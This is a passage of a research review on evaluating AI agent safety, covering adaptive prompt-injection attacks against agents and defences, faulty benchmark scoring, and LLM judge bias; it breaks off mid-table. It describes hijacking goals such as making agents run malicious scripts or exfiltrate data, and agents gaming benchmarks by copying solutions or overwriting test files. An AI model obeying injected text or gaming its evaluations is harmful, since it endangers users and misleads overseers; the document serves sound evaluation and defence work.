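*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, showed how large the gap can be for an agent. For its retest, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, used the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released three months earlier. This model was among the most resistant to AgentDojo's existing attacks, and much more resistant than the previous version.

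CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace. They tested the attacks on the remaining tasks, so the attacks could not succeed merely by fitting the tasks they were made for. The strongest new attack had an ASR of 81%, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

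CAISI also added kinds of harm that AgentDojo had not covered, such as running an attacker's program on the user's computer, copying out large amounts of data, and sending personalised phishing emails. Across five attacker goals, the average ASR was 57% with one attempt per case and 80% with 25 attempts. If every attempt in every case had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would have succeeded in nearly every case. Attacks therefore probably failed consistently in some cases and succeeded only occasionally in others.

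The average hid large differences between the goals. Attempts to make the agent download and run a malicious script often succeeded, and success would let an attacker do many other things. Attempts to steal a large amount of data succeeded much less often, but CAISI argues that the consequences are too serious to ignore. The ASR counts sending a harmless email to a stranger as one success, the same as running the script.

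The retest shows that 11% was a poor estimate of this model's vulnerability. CAISI did not try the new attacks on the model's rivals or on its previous version, so the model's rank may still be correct.

### Retests of published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve defences for language models. Most of the defences had ASRs near zero in their original evaluations. Some add warnings or reminders to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, and some screen text with a detector. Others run a hidden check for signs that outside text has changed what the model is doing. For each defence, the researchers chose the kinds of attack they thought most likely to work, including automated search and attacks from a public competition with more than 500 participants.

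In the retest, most of the twelve defences had an ASR above 90%. MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections, had a reported ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% in the retest. PIGuard, a detector of injected text, did somewhat better, with an ASR of 71% when it protected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The retest left out defences that set the agent's plan before it reads any outside text. Attacks on these defences are bound to fail in most of the selected cases, so the results are not evidence that every defence can be broken. However, these defences suit fewer tasks, which reduces utility.

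Ma and colleagues included four defences that restrict what an agent may do. CaMeL and ROPE track where the values in a tool call came from, while Progent and DRIFT check the agent's actions against rules or a plan derived from the user's request. AutoDojo, their benchmark, takes 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments. For each attacker goal and place in the data, a language model proposes six successive versions of the injected text. It learns only how many cases each version won, and does not know which defence is in use. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini:

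| Defence | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, AutoDojo | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Reminder | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
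| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |

In several rows AutoDojo did worse than the fixed attack, because Ma and colleagues did not let it return an existing attack unchanged. A real attacker could use whichever of the two worked better, so the higher figure in each row is the tighter lower bound on what an attacker can achieve.

The four defences that restrict actions did best against AutoDojo, but these results should be read with caution. CaMeL stopped every attack on GPT-4o-mini but removed most of the agent's usefulness. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also developed ROPE. Progent and DRIFT each rely on a second language model. To save money, the researchers developed the attacks with a cheaper second model than the one in the final test, so the attacks were less well adapted to these two defences than to the others.

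### Which rankings change

PIGuard tied for first place against the fixed attack but came sixth of ten against AutoDojo. The two rankings still have a rank correlation of 0.83, because most of the other defences moved little. Rankings can therefore be highly correlated even when they differ at the top, where people look when choosing a defence.

The results of Nasr and colleagues allow a similar comparison for seven defences on 80 AgentDojo cases:

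| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | Llama 3.3 70B, fixed | Llama 3.3 70B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 1% | 61% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 23% | 95% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 31% | 94% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 25% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 35% | 99% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 28% | 99% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 33% | 82% |

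On Llama, fixed attacks succeeded 25% of the time against Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text, and 33% of the time against Google's detector Model Armor. Adaptive attacks reversed the order, succeeding 100% of the time against Prompt Sandwiching and 82% of the time against Model Armor. The rank correlation between the defences' results under fixed and adaptive attacks is 0.20 on Llama and 0.74 on Gemini. Both coefficients are very uncertain because there are only seven defences. Differences of a few points between rates near 100% are not meaningful.

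Nasr and colleagues warn against using their numbers to compare defences. The twelve defences were not all tested on the same benchmarks. Even within this table, the attacker received the detectors' scores as feedback, and a defence that only changes the prompt produces no such scores. For Protect AI, the researchers also removed attacker goals that could not succeed for technical reasons.

There is less evidence that adaptive attacks reorder models. Without a defence, AutoDojo's five models ranked in the same order under fixed and adaptive attacks, from Claude Haiku 4.5 with the lowest ASR (0.3% fixed, 1.8% adaptive) to GPT-4o-mini with the highest (58.6% and 52.4%). The four undefended models in the other study also kept their order, apart from a tie at 100%. One pair of models switched order when protected by DataFilter, which removes suspected instructions from incoming text. GPT-4o-mini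 had a lower ASR than Gemini 2.5 Flash under the fixed attack (12.6% to 14.4%) but a higher one under AutoDojo (33.4% to 26.5%). The gap under the fixed attack is small enough to be due to chance.

The difference may arise because a detector can learn the wording of known attacks, whereas a model's resistance may depend on more general training. But samples of five and four models are small, and neither study chose models whose developers had trained them on AgentDojo's attacks.

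Fixed attacks often cannot be used to rank defences. Against GPT-5 Mini, they had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% without a defence and with each of the seven defences in the table. Adaptive attacks had ASRs ranging from 47% with Spotlighting, which marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text, to 81% with Protect AI.

Old attacks are likely to be least informative about the most resistant models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI's analysis of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, reports that successful attacks on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A collection of attacks that worked on weak models may therefore miss most of the attacks that would work on a strong one.

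### The cost in comparability

Fixed tests are useful because they take few resources to run and let two laboratories run exactly the same attacks on different systems. A high attack success rate (ASR) for old attacks is also enough to reject a defence, since better attacks can only do more damage. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes a newer adaptive testing tool, reports that most published defences have results on AgentDojo, so these defences share at least one point of comparison.

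An adaptive ASR depends on the tester as well as the system. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, had a language model write attacks for 80 AgentDojo cases and changed only which model did the writing. Some attacks were tailored to one task, while others were meant to work across many tasks:

| Target and type of attack | ASR, GPT-5-mini as attacker | ASR, GPT-5 as attacker |
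|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, tailored | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, reusable | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5, tailored | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5, reusable | 0.4% | 4.7% |

A researcher using the weaker attacker would conclude that Qwen3-4B is far more vulnerable to tailored attacks than to reusable ones, but the difference disappears with the stronger attacker. If one laboratory tested its model with GPT-5-mini and another used GPT-5, the ranking of their models could reflect the choice of attacker.

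The two large retests give different results for PIGuard and Protect AI. In the retest by Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard had a lower adaptive ASR than Protect AI on all four models, by 19 to 33 points. In AutoDojo, it had a higher one on three of five models. The rates themselves differ even more. PIGuard's was 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro in the first study and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash in AutoDojo. The studies used different models, cases and attackers. Attackers in the first study had up to 800 queries per case and access to the detector's scores, while those in AutoDojo had six rounds and a count of successes.

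Human testers add further variation. In one challenge from Nasr and colleagues' competition, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, and 23.8% succeeded when the detector PromptGuard protected it. A filter that only screens incoming text is unlikely to have made the agent so much easier to attack. More likely, the people who worked on the two versions differed in skill or effort. Dziemian and colleagues also acknowledge that participants spread their efforts unevenly over models and scenarios, and that a few skilled people had a large influence on the results.

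An attack can be adaptive and still be a weak test. On undefended GPT-4o-mini, the best of four earlier adaptive methods had an ASR of 23.1% when Ma and colleagues gave it the same budget as AutoDojo, compared with 58.6% for AgentDojo's fixed attack. Two of the four methods normally use much larger budgets and did better with them, but a developer who ran only the low-budget version would have greatly underestimated the risk.

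Adaptive tests are also slow to run. One method that Hofer and colleagues used took about 0.6 hours per run on a data-centre processor, so 80 cases with four runs each would take about 190 hours for a single target model. Such long run times encourage small samples and single runs. Ma and colleagues report no confidence intervals for this reason, and say they therefore draw conclusions only from large gaps.

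### Attempts, budget and attacker knowledge

Some of this variation is easier to handle when testers report the attacker's resources. The number of attempts matters most when the system is resistant. Against GPT-5, Hofer and colleagues' tailored and reusable attacks had nearly the same attack success rate, 4.5% and 4.7%. Within four separate attempts, however, the tailored attacks succeeded in about 14% of cases and the reusable ones in 30%.

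Testers also have to say what counts as an attempt. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, participants could see an attack's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Selecting attacks after a competition can change the success rate much more. In an earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, about 3% of 1.8 million attacks succeeded, but a benchmark that the organisers built from those data has an ASR near 100% on every agent tested.

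A baseline with the same number of attempts helps to separate the effect of an attack method from the effect of trying repeatedly. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each without a jailbreak, and for 83% of the requests at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had a reported ASR of 88% on the same model with about as many tries. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but the jailbreak may account for only a small part of that 88%.

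An attacker's budget is easiest to interpret when success is plotted against queries or rounds. AutoDojo's ASR against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve, so doubling the standard budget would not have changed the conclusion. Nasr and colleagues report that on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 without a defence and 46 with PIGuard, excluding cases that never succeeded. The defence therefore made successful attacks take more queries, which matters if each failed attempt risks alerting someone.

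What the attacker knows can change a defence's rank. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares its actions. On Llama 3.3, MELON had an ASR of 76% when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, lower than Model Armor's 82%. When the attacker knew the published method and its implementation, MELON's ASR rose to 95%, higher than Model Armor's.

More information does not always help an automated attacker. When Ma and colleagues gave their attacker PIGuard's internal scores and the reasons for each failure, its attack success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because it concentrated on getting past the detector and wrote instructions that the agent was less likely to follow. A skilled person could have ignored the extra information, so the drop reflects a weakness in the automated attacker and is not evidence that the defence is strong.

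How much knowledge an evaluation should assume the attacker has depends on the question being asked. Carlini and colleagues assume a fully informed attacker because a published defence will not stay secret. Ma and colleagues assume an uninformed one because they want to know what an ordinary criminal with access to a commercial language model could do. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, participants saw the agent's conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. The organisers describe the resulting success rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks of this kind. Participants did know more than most real attackers would, but a competition cannot establish an upper bound, because more skilled attackers might have found attacks that no participant tried.

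## Inspections of benchmark tasks, code and scoring

Even the strongest attack reveals little if the benchmark records its outcome wrongly. Several research groups have examined benchmarks' tasks and code, or recorded runs, to check whether the benchmarks measure success correctly. Most studied capability tests, such as programming tests, but many of the faults they found can also occur in safety tests.

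### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names two conditions for trusting an agent benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test, so a task with a shortcut lacks it. Outcome validity means that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. A software test that passes faulty code does not meet this condition.

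Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how developers report results, and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. They then ran experiments to measure the effect of particular faults, and used the checklist to repair an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench.

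| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (tau-bench), airline tasks | Leaving the database unchanged counts as success in 38% of tasks | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the files that test their work | A score of 100% is possible without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | Correctness overstated by 31 points |
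| WebArena | Scorers accept irrelevant extra text and some empty replies | Success overstated by 1.4% to 5.2% |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | Success understated by 28 points |
| CVE-Bench | The scorer looks for a command in a log, not for its effect | Success overstated by 32.5 points |

In τ-bench, an agent handles customers' requests to an airline or a shop. Some customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should leave the booking alone. An agent that does nothing therefore passes these tasks without knowing any rules. It scores 38% on the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent that used GPT-4o. Only 6% of the retail tasks are of this kind, so doing nothing would earn 6% there.

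KernelBench tests whether models can write fast programs for graphics processors. In one published collection, the measured share of correct programs was 31 percentage points higher than the corrected share, so at least 31% of the programs that passed were wrong.

CVE-Bench is the closest of these benchmarks to security work because it tests whether agents can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The scorer checked only whether the pause command appeared in the database's log, but a command could be logged without running. A second fault let agents contact a forbidden server directly, without making the vulnerable application do it. Zhu and colleagues noticed this second fault because agents passed that test suspiciously often. Fixing it lowered success rates by 10 points.

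### The same faults in safety tests

A broken website lowers an agent's capability score, but a fault can raise a safety score, because a good result in a safety test often means that something did not happen. In a misuse test, for example, a broken tool would stop the agent from finishing the crime and make it look safer. Trivial strategies can also score well on safety benchmarks. Doing nothing gives a perfect attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo, and always answering "unsafe" gets a higher F1 score on R-Judge than some real models, as Wang and colleagues showed.

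In a test like CVE-Bench, a scorer that counts failed attempts as successes makes agents look more capable, and therefore more dangerous if readers treat the score as a measure of risk. In an injection test, a scorer that searched the agent's messages for the attacker's address would count the attack as successful even if the agent had quoted the address in a warning to its user.

Zhu and colleagues chose the ten benchmarks in their assessment for popularity and variety, and none of them measures whether an agent behaves safely. Their results show which faults to look for in safety benchmarks, but the percentages do not show how common those faults are there.

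### Shortcuts in recorded runs

A benchmark may contain a shortcut that no agent takes. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for three things in each run: an exposure, where the benchmark gave the agent access to an answer or some control over the score; evidence that the agent used it; and a score that overstated the agent's ability as a result. An agent that opened a hidden answer file but ignored its contents would not count. A score can also mislead when the agent has not sought a shortcut. For example, the benchmark WildClawBench gave full credit for an empty submission.

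Their method, HackDetect, takes the task description, the log of the agent's actions, its submitted work and the record of its score. A filter selects suspicious events, and a language model, usually GPT-5.5, assesses whether each one meets the three conditions. The model must cite evidence, and further checks compare its answer with the original records. On 53 human-labelled runs, HackDetect correctly flagged 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied a solution and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which it had worked out the answer.

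Shao and colleagues applied the method to 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. Grouping their results by how they selected the runs gives:

| Runs | Number | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 331 | 67.0% |
| AutoLab | 36 | 24 | 66.7% |
| Five sets chosen because the runs looked suspicious | 478 | 55 | 11.5% |
| All others | 1,377 | 21 | 1.5% |

The two high rates are thus exceptions. Frontier Science takes its questions from research papers, and agents often found the paper online and copied its solution. The 67% also covers only runs that passed, 494 of the 960. The true share could be higher, because HackDetect missed about a quarter of the copied solutions in the labelled sample.

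To measure how much shortcuts raised scores, Shao and colleagues compared scores with and without them in five cases. The differences ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest was on Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. Other differences between the two groups of runs may explain part of that gap. Because all five cases are shortcuts that worked, they do not show the average score inflation on any benchmark.

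*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to search a benchmark systematically for flaws and build a program that exploits them, using only information and actions available during a normal run. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten capability benchmarks and reached nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. One of the nine was SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, but Shao and colleagues flagged only 22% of its runs even after selecting suspicious ones. The extent to which a benchmark can be exploited is therefore a poor guide to how inflated its published scores are.

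BenchJack's results also show that closing one shortcut may not be enough. After a first round of repairs, the original exploits almost always failed, but a new search found others. That round cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds brought the share below 10% on those four, which already kept the agent well separated from the scorer. Some of the other benchmarks ran both in the same place and would need a new design.

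### Reviews of benchmark design

Three reviews cover far more benchmarks in less depth, mostly by reading what their developers published. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, examined 210 safety benchmarks:

| Feature | Share of 210 |
|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 89% |
| Tests only kinds of risk that were known in advance | 81% |
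| Uses a pass or fail rate as its main or only measure | 79% |
| Tests single exchanges with the model | 68% |
| Bases its definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 38% |
| States which risks it covers and leaves out | 34% |

They describe these counts as indicative trends rather than precise measurements. Benchmarks with fixed data are open to the problem seen with old attacks, and benchmarks that test single exchanges cannot capture harm that an agent does over many steps. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for them.

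Yu and colleagues also suggest weighting failure rates by how often each kind of request occurs in real conversations. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 81% of test requests about violence and extremism and 85% of those about sexual content, so it looks slightly weaker on violence. But sexual requests were more than seven times as common in a large collection of real chats. Multiplying the two rates gives about 1.5 unrefused requests per 1,000 conversations for violence and 9 for sexual content. (The paper prints different products for these two categories, which do not follow from its own formula.)

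This weighting estimates exposure, not a model's safety. In the paper's example, on teenagers who mention suicide attempts, the estimated harm from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol is about 14 times that from Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5, although both models gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. The estimates differ largely because the paper assigns 59% of users to OpenAI and 3% to Anthropic, so they are no basis for choosing between the two models.

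*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024. Most of these benchmarks test capability. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a small difference in rank was due to chance. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Of the papers that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the papers, and agreement on the 46 papers read by two experts was moderate (kappa = 0.52).

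*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores benchmarks on how well they guard against faults. Its system, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways a benchmark could mislead decision-makers, and 196 countermeasures. Each failure starts with a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood of 1, and a benchmark earns points for every measure that lowers either. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access lowers the likelihood from 1 to 0.3, which earns 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.56 points.

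The 26 benchmarks assessed all had substantial weaknesses. They scored worst on longevity, which is how long a benchmark stays informative after release. On a scale from 0 to 100, 24 of them scored 28 or less, mainly because their developers had published the test items. Publication lets other researchers check and repeat a test, but it also lets model developers train on the items. The two exceptions, AILuminate and the private version of ARC-AGI, keep their items secret.

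The severities and likelihoods in BenchRisk are expert judgements, not measured effects. When five reviewers scored the same benchmark separately, their agreement was again moderate, at 0.53. AILuminate had the highest average score, 74, and its developers include at least one person who worked on BenchRisk. A high score means a benchmark's developers took many precautions. McGregor and colleagues did not test whether such benchmarks rank models more accurately.

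### Text matching and LLM judges

Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed scored at least some answers by exact matching, and 17.1% used an LLM judge. Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. Searching for a key phrase avoids some of these errors, but it can accept "the ticket is not refundable" when the right answer is "refundable", or an answer that lists every possibility. An LLM judge can handle both cases but makes other mistakes. WebArena's judge, for example, accepted empty replies on tasks where the correct answer was "not applicable".

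A matching rule makes the same mistake every time and anyone can read it, but checking an LLM judge requires human labels. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 responses to attacks. Even after discussion, they could classify only 132 as clearly a refusal or clearly harmful. GPT-4o agreed with them on 103 of these (78%), and Meta's Llama-Guard on 102. The sample was chosen to include many responses on which automatic judges disagreed, so both judges would probably agree with people more often on ordinary responses.

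The largest of these checks, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), used 6,642 human labels of outputs from four open models under five kinds of attack. An automatic judge had flagged all the outputs as harmful, but people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other safety judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Averaging their scores did not help much because they were often wrong about the same outputs.

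The near-chance result applies only to this selection of outputs. The human labellers never saw the obvious refusals, which any judge gets right. The selection is still relevant because an evaluation would have counted these outputs as successful attacks.

Repeated tries also give a judge more chances to wrongly flag a harmless output. Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request, had the highest measured attack success rate in one comparison on Google's Gemma-3-1B. When the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged outputs that were actually harmful, Best-of-N dropped to last place. This correction removes false successes but does not add real successes that the judge missed, so the corrected order is also uncertain.

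That result changes the ranking of attacks rather than models, but some evidence suggests that judges also err more on some models than on others. When the researchers sent undisguised harmful requests, one judge was right on 45% of the outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

Errors that fall on all models at random do much less damage. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries, simulated such errors 1,000 times by flipping labels at the rates its judges had disagreed, and at higher rates. The simulated rankings correlated with the original at 0.93 to 0.98 on average. The paper acknowledges that this simulation cannot detect a judge that favours a particular model.

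### Judges from the tested model's developer

Judges often favour their own developer's models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to score other models in their own family higher, though some older Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average.

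Simple comparisons of judges' scores can mistake general leniency for favouritism. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of psychological safety in chatbots, a Gemini judge gave Gemini's replies an average of 4.14, while two other judges gave the same replies 3.16. But the Gemini judge was lenient in general, flagging 1.5% of replies for unsafe advice, compared with 15.3% for a Claude judge. A judge that is equally lenient to every model raises all their scores without changing their order.

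*GAUGE* (2026) separates the two effects in a study of agents on ordinary tasks. It measures how much higher a Claude judge rates Claude agents than a GPT judge does, then subtracts the same difference for other agents. The remainder was 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. The two judges' rankings of the agents still correlated at 0.92. The order changed more when the GPT judge repeated the grading, with an average correlation of 0.74 between its five runs.

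Two studies from 2026 measured the effect on safety results directly. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests how agents act in risky situations, used a panel of three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each of four models from these companies, the researchers replaced the judge from the model's own developer with one from DeepSeek and regraded 250 runs. The share of runs graded safe changed by at most 2.0 points, and none of the four changes was statistically significant. In a benchmark with a single judge, there would be no other judges to offset a biased one.

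*CAREBench* (2026), which tests models on child safety, used a statistical model to account for each judge's strictness and each tested model's quality. Judges were still somewhat less likely to call a reply unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family, but correcting for this did not substantially change the models' ranking.

On this evidence, judges favour models from their own developer, but this bias is a smaller threat to safety rankings than judges' general unreliability. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental-health conversations, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite agreed on whether a reply was harmful in only 41% to 62% of cases, depending on which model wrote it. Favouritism could still decide the order of two models whose scores are a point or two apart. ODCV-Bench does not let a model grade its own runs, but a judge may favour other models from the same developer.

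### From a fault to its effect on a ranking

As with the pitfalls in published papers, finding a fault does not show how it affects a ranking. If every model left the bookings unchanged in τ-bench's impossible airline tasks, those tasks would add 38 points to every airline score without changing the order. But suppose model L solves 20% of the possible tasks and changes nothing in the others, while model M solves 45% of the possible tasks and wrongly changes bookings in half of the impossible ones. L scores 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.20 = 50% and M scores 0.19 + 0.62 × 0.45 = 47%, so L ranks first although it solves fewer than half as many of the possible tasks.

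A serious fault in Frontier Science apparently did not change the order of the models. Shao and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 passed 283 of 480 runs (59%) and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed 211 of 480 (44%). Without the flagged passes, the rates fall to 21% and 13%, and GPT-5.5 stays ahead. This calculation is rough, because some agents that copied a solution might have passed without copying.

SWE-bench, by contrast, had scoring faults that changed the order of the agents. It asks agents to repair reported bugs in real software and checks the repairs with the software's own tests. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write additional tests, ran them on the agents' and human developers' repairs, and examined by hand any case where the results differed. They also fixed the program that reads the test results. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had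 already checked, the new tests exposed gaps in the original tests for 26 tasks. Of the 584 repairs that had passed those original tests, 92 were wrong.

With both corrections, 11 agents (24% of entries) changed rank on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, and 18 (41%) changed rank on the smaller SWE-bench Lite. Gaps in the tests for only 5% of tasks could contribute to so many changes because leaderboard scores are often close together. Some of the changes were small. For example, the top two agents on SWE-bench Verified became tied for first.

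The researchers did not have to rerun any agent, because they could apply the new tests to stored repairs. Similarly, a developer who has kept the full records of each run can fix a faulty safety scorer and rescore those runs. But if the task itself was faulty, for example because an injection never reached the agent or a broken tool prevented a crime, the records cannot show what the agent would otherwise have done, so somebody has to repair the task and rerun every model on it.

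## Twelve models on four benchmarks: the 2026 study that found no agreement

In May 2026, Li and colleagues compared how four agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same twelve models and found no evidence that the rankings agreed. However, the scores from one benchmark, AgentDojo, may run in the opposite direction to the one stated, and the result changes considerably if they do.

### The catalogue of 40 benchmarks

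The comparison is part of a larger survey. Between January and March 2026, Li and colleagues searched academic databases and conference proceedings for benchmarks that test agents able to act, that explicitly measure safety, and that are described in enough detail to be repeated. They found 40 published by early 2026, including two from 2023, and 17 of the 40 were peer-reviewed. They catalogued five related works separately, including R-Judge and two defence frameworks.

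They sorted the 40 benchmarks by the risks they cover and by six features of their method:

| Feature | Number of benchmarks, of 40 |
|---|---|
| Source of pressure | Text in the agent's environment 13, other agents 9, the task or its incentives 8, the agent's own tendencies 6, the user 4 |
| Environment | Sandboxed 34, containerized 4, live 1, imitated by a language model 1 |
| Agent's powers | Fixed set of tools 26, open-ended tools 7, long-term planning or memory 6, text only 1 |
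| Scoring | Rules 28, LLM judge 7, both 4, human-written rubrics 1 |
| What counts as a failure | A single action 16, a pattern of behaviour 11, the outcome of a task 10, an underlying disposition 3 |
| Usefulness | Not reported 24, reported separately 12, combined with safety in one score 3, unnecessary refusals measured 1 |

In a sandboxed benchmark, the agent uses real or imitation tools in isolation from the outside world. In a containerized benchmark, it uses real software inside a sealed-off system. The 24 benchmarks that report only safety cannot distinguish a safe model from one that refuses everything.

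Nine benchmarks are mainly about multi-agent systems and seven are mainly about memory. No benchmark is mainly about robustness, though seven touch on it. Robustness here means behaving consistently when a request is reworded and not letting small errors grow over a long task.

Although six benchmarks are devoted to memory, they all test deliberate attacks in sandboxes. None tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when its software summarises a long conversation to save space, which can happen without an attacker.

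One person assigned the risk labels. Three language models then reviewed all 450 labels for the 45 works and suggested no change to 99.1% of them. Li and colleagues warn that this probably overstates reliability, because the models saw the existing labels. At least two of the method labels are also doubtful. Li and colleagues count AgentHarm among the 24 that report safety alone, although each of its harmful tasks has a harmless counterpart. They label AgentDojo as containerized, but Debenedetti and colleagues built its original environments from simple data objects that represent things like an inbox or a calendar.

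### Whether realistic environments reveal more unsafe behaviour

Li and colleagues conclude that unsafe rates are consistently higher on more realistic benchmarks. Their main example is OpenAgentSafety, in which agents use a real command line, browser and messaging software. Agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of its safety-vulnerable tasks, even when the user asked for nothing harmful. They contrast this with a failure rate of 23.9% on ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools' responses.

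Comparing these two results does not isolate the effect of realism, because the benchmarks also used different models, tasks and scoring methods. The 23.9% is the rate for the safest agent tested on ToolEmu. OpenAgentSafety has 356 tasks that run over several turns, and its rate covers only the tasks in which something could go wrong. ToolEmu has 144 test cases and uses a language model to grade them. Human reviewers accepted 68.8% of the failures it identified as real risks.

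Other benchmarks in the catalogue show the opposite. On WASP, the only one labelled live, attackers reached their final goal in at most about 17% of cases. On Agent Security Bench, a sandboxed test that also covers injection, the highest average ASR was 84.3%. This comparison also mixes models and tasks, so it shows that the pattern is inconsistent, but not that realism lowers the rate.

The proposed explanation is also weak. Li and colleagues refer to "security by incompetence", WASP's term for capability confounding, but this cannot by itself explain why unsafe rates would be higher in realistic tests. Realistic software is usually harder to operate than an imitation, so incompetence should prevent more attacks and lower those rates.

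An experiment on realism would give the same models the same tasks twice, once with real tools and once with imitations. The comparison of twelve models was not designed to test realism. Its two benchmarks labelled sandboxed and two labelled containerized also differ in the source of pressure, the scoring and much else.

### Design of the comparison

Li and colleagues ran three of the benchmarks themselves:

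- For AgentHarm, they used 50 of the public harmful tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the judge for every model. The score is the "unsafe full score". All the values are multiples of 0.02, so it appears to be the share of the 50 tasks on which the agent earned full credit.
- For AgentDojo, they took 50 injection cases from each of five workspaces and averaged the results. The fifth, Workspace Plus, is a later extension of the office workspace.
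- For InjecAgent, they used the first 25 cases that require one harmful action and the first 25 that require stealing data. They chose the stronger version of the attack because the basic version almost never worked on most of the models.

For the fourth benchmark, ODCV-Bench, they took scores from a table published with the benchmark instead of running it again. Li and Fung had also helped create ODCV-Bench. The table covers all 40 scenarios in both versions, with 78 to 80 usable runs per model.

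Higher scores are meant to be less safe in every column. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo, as printed | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
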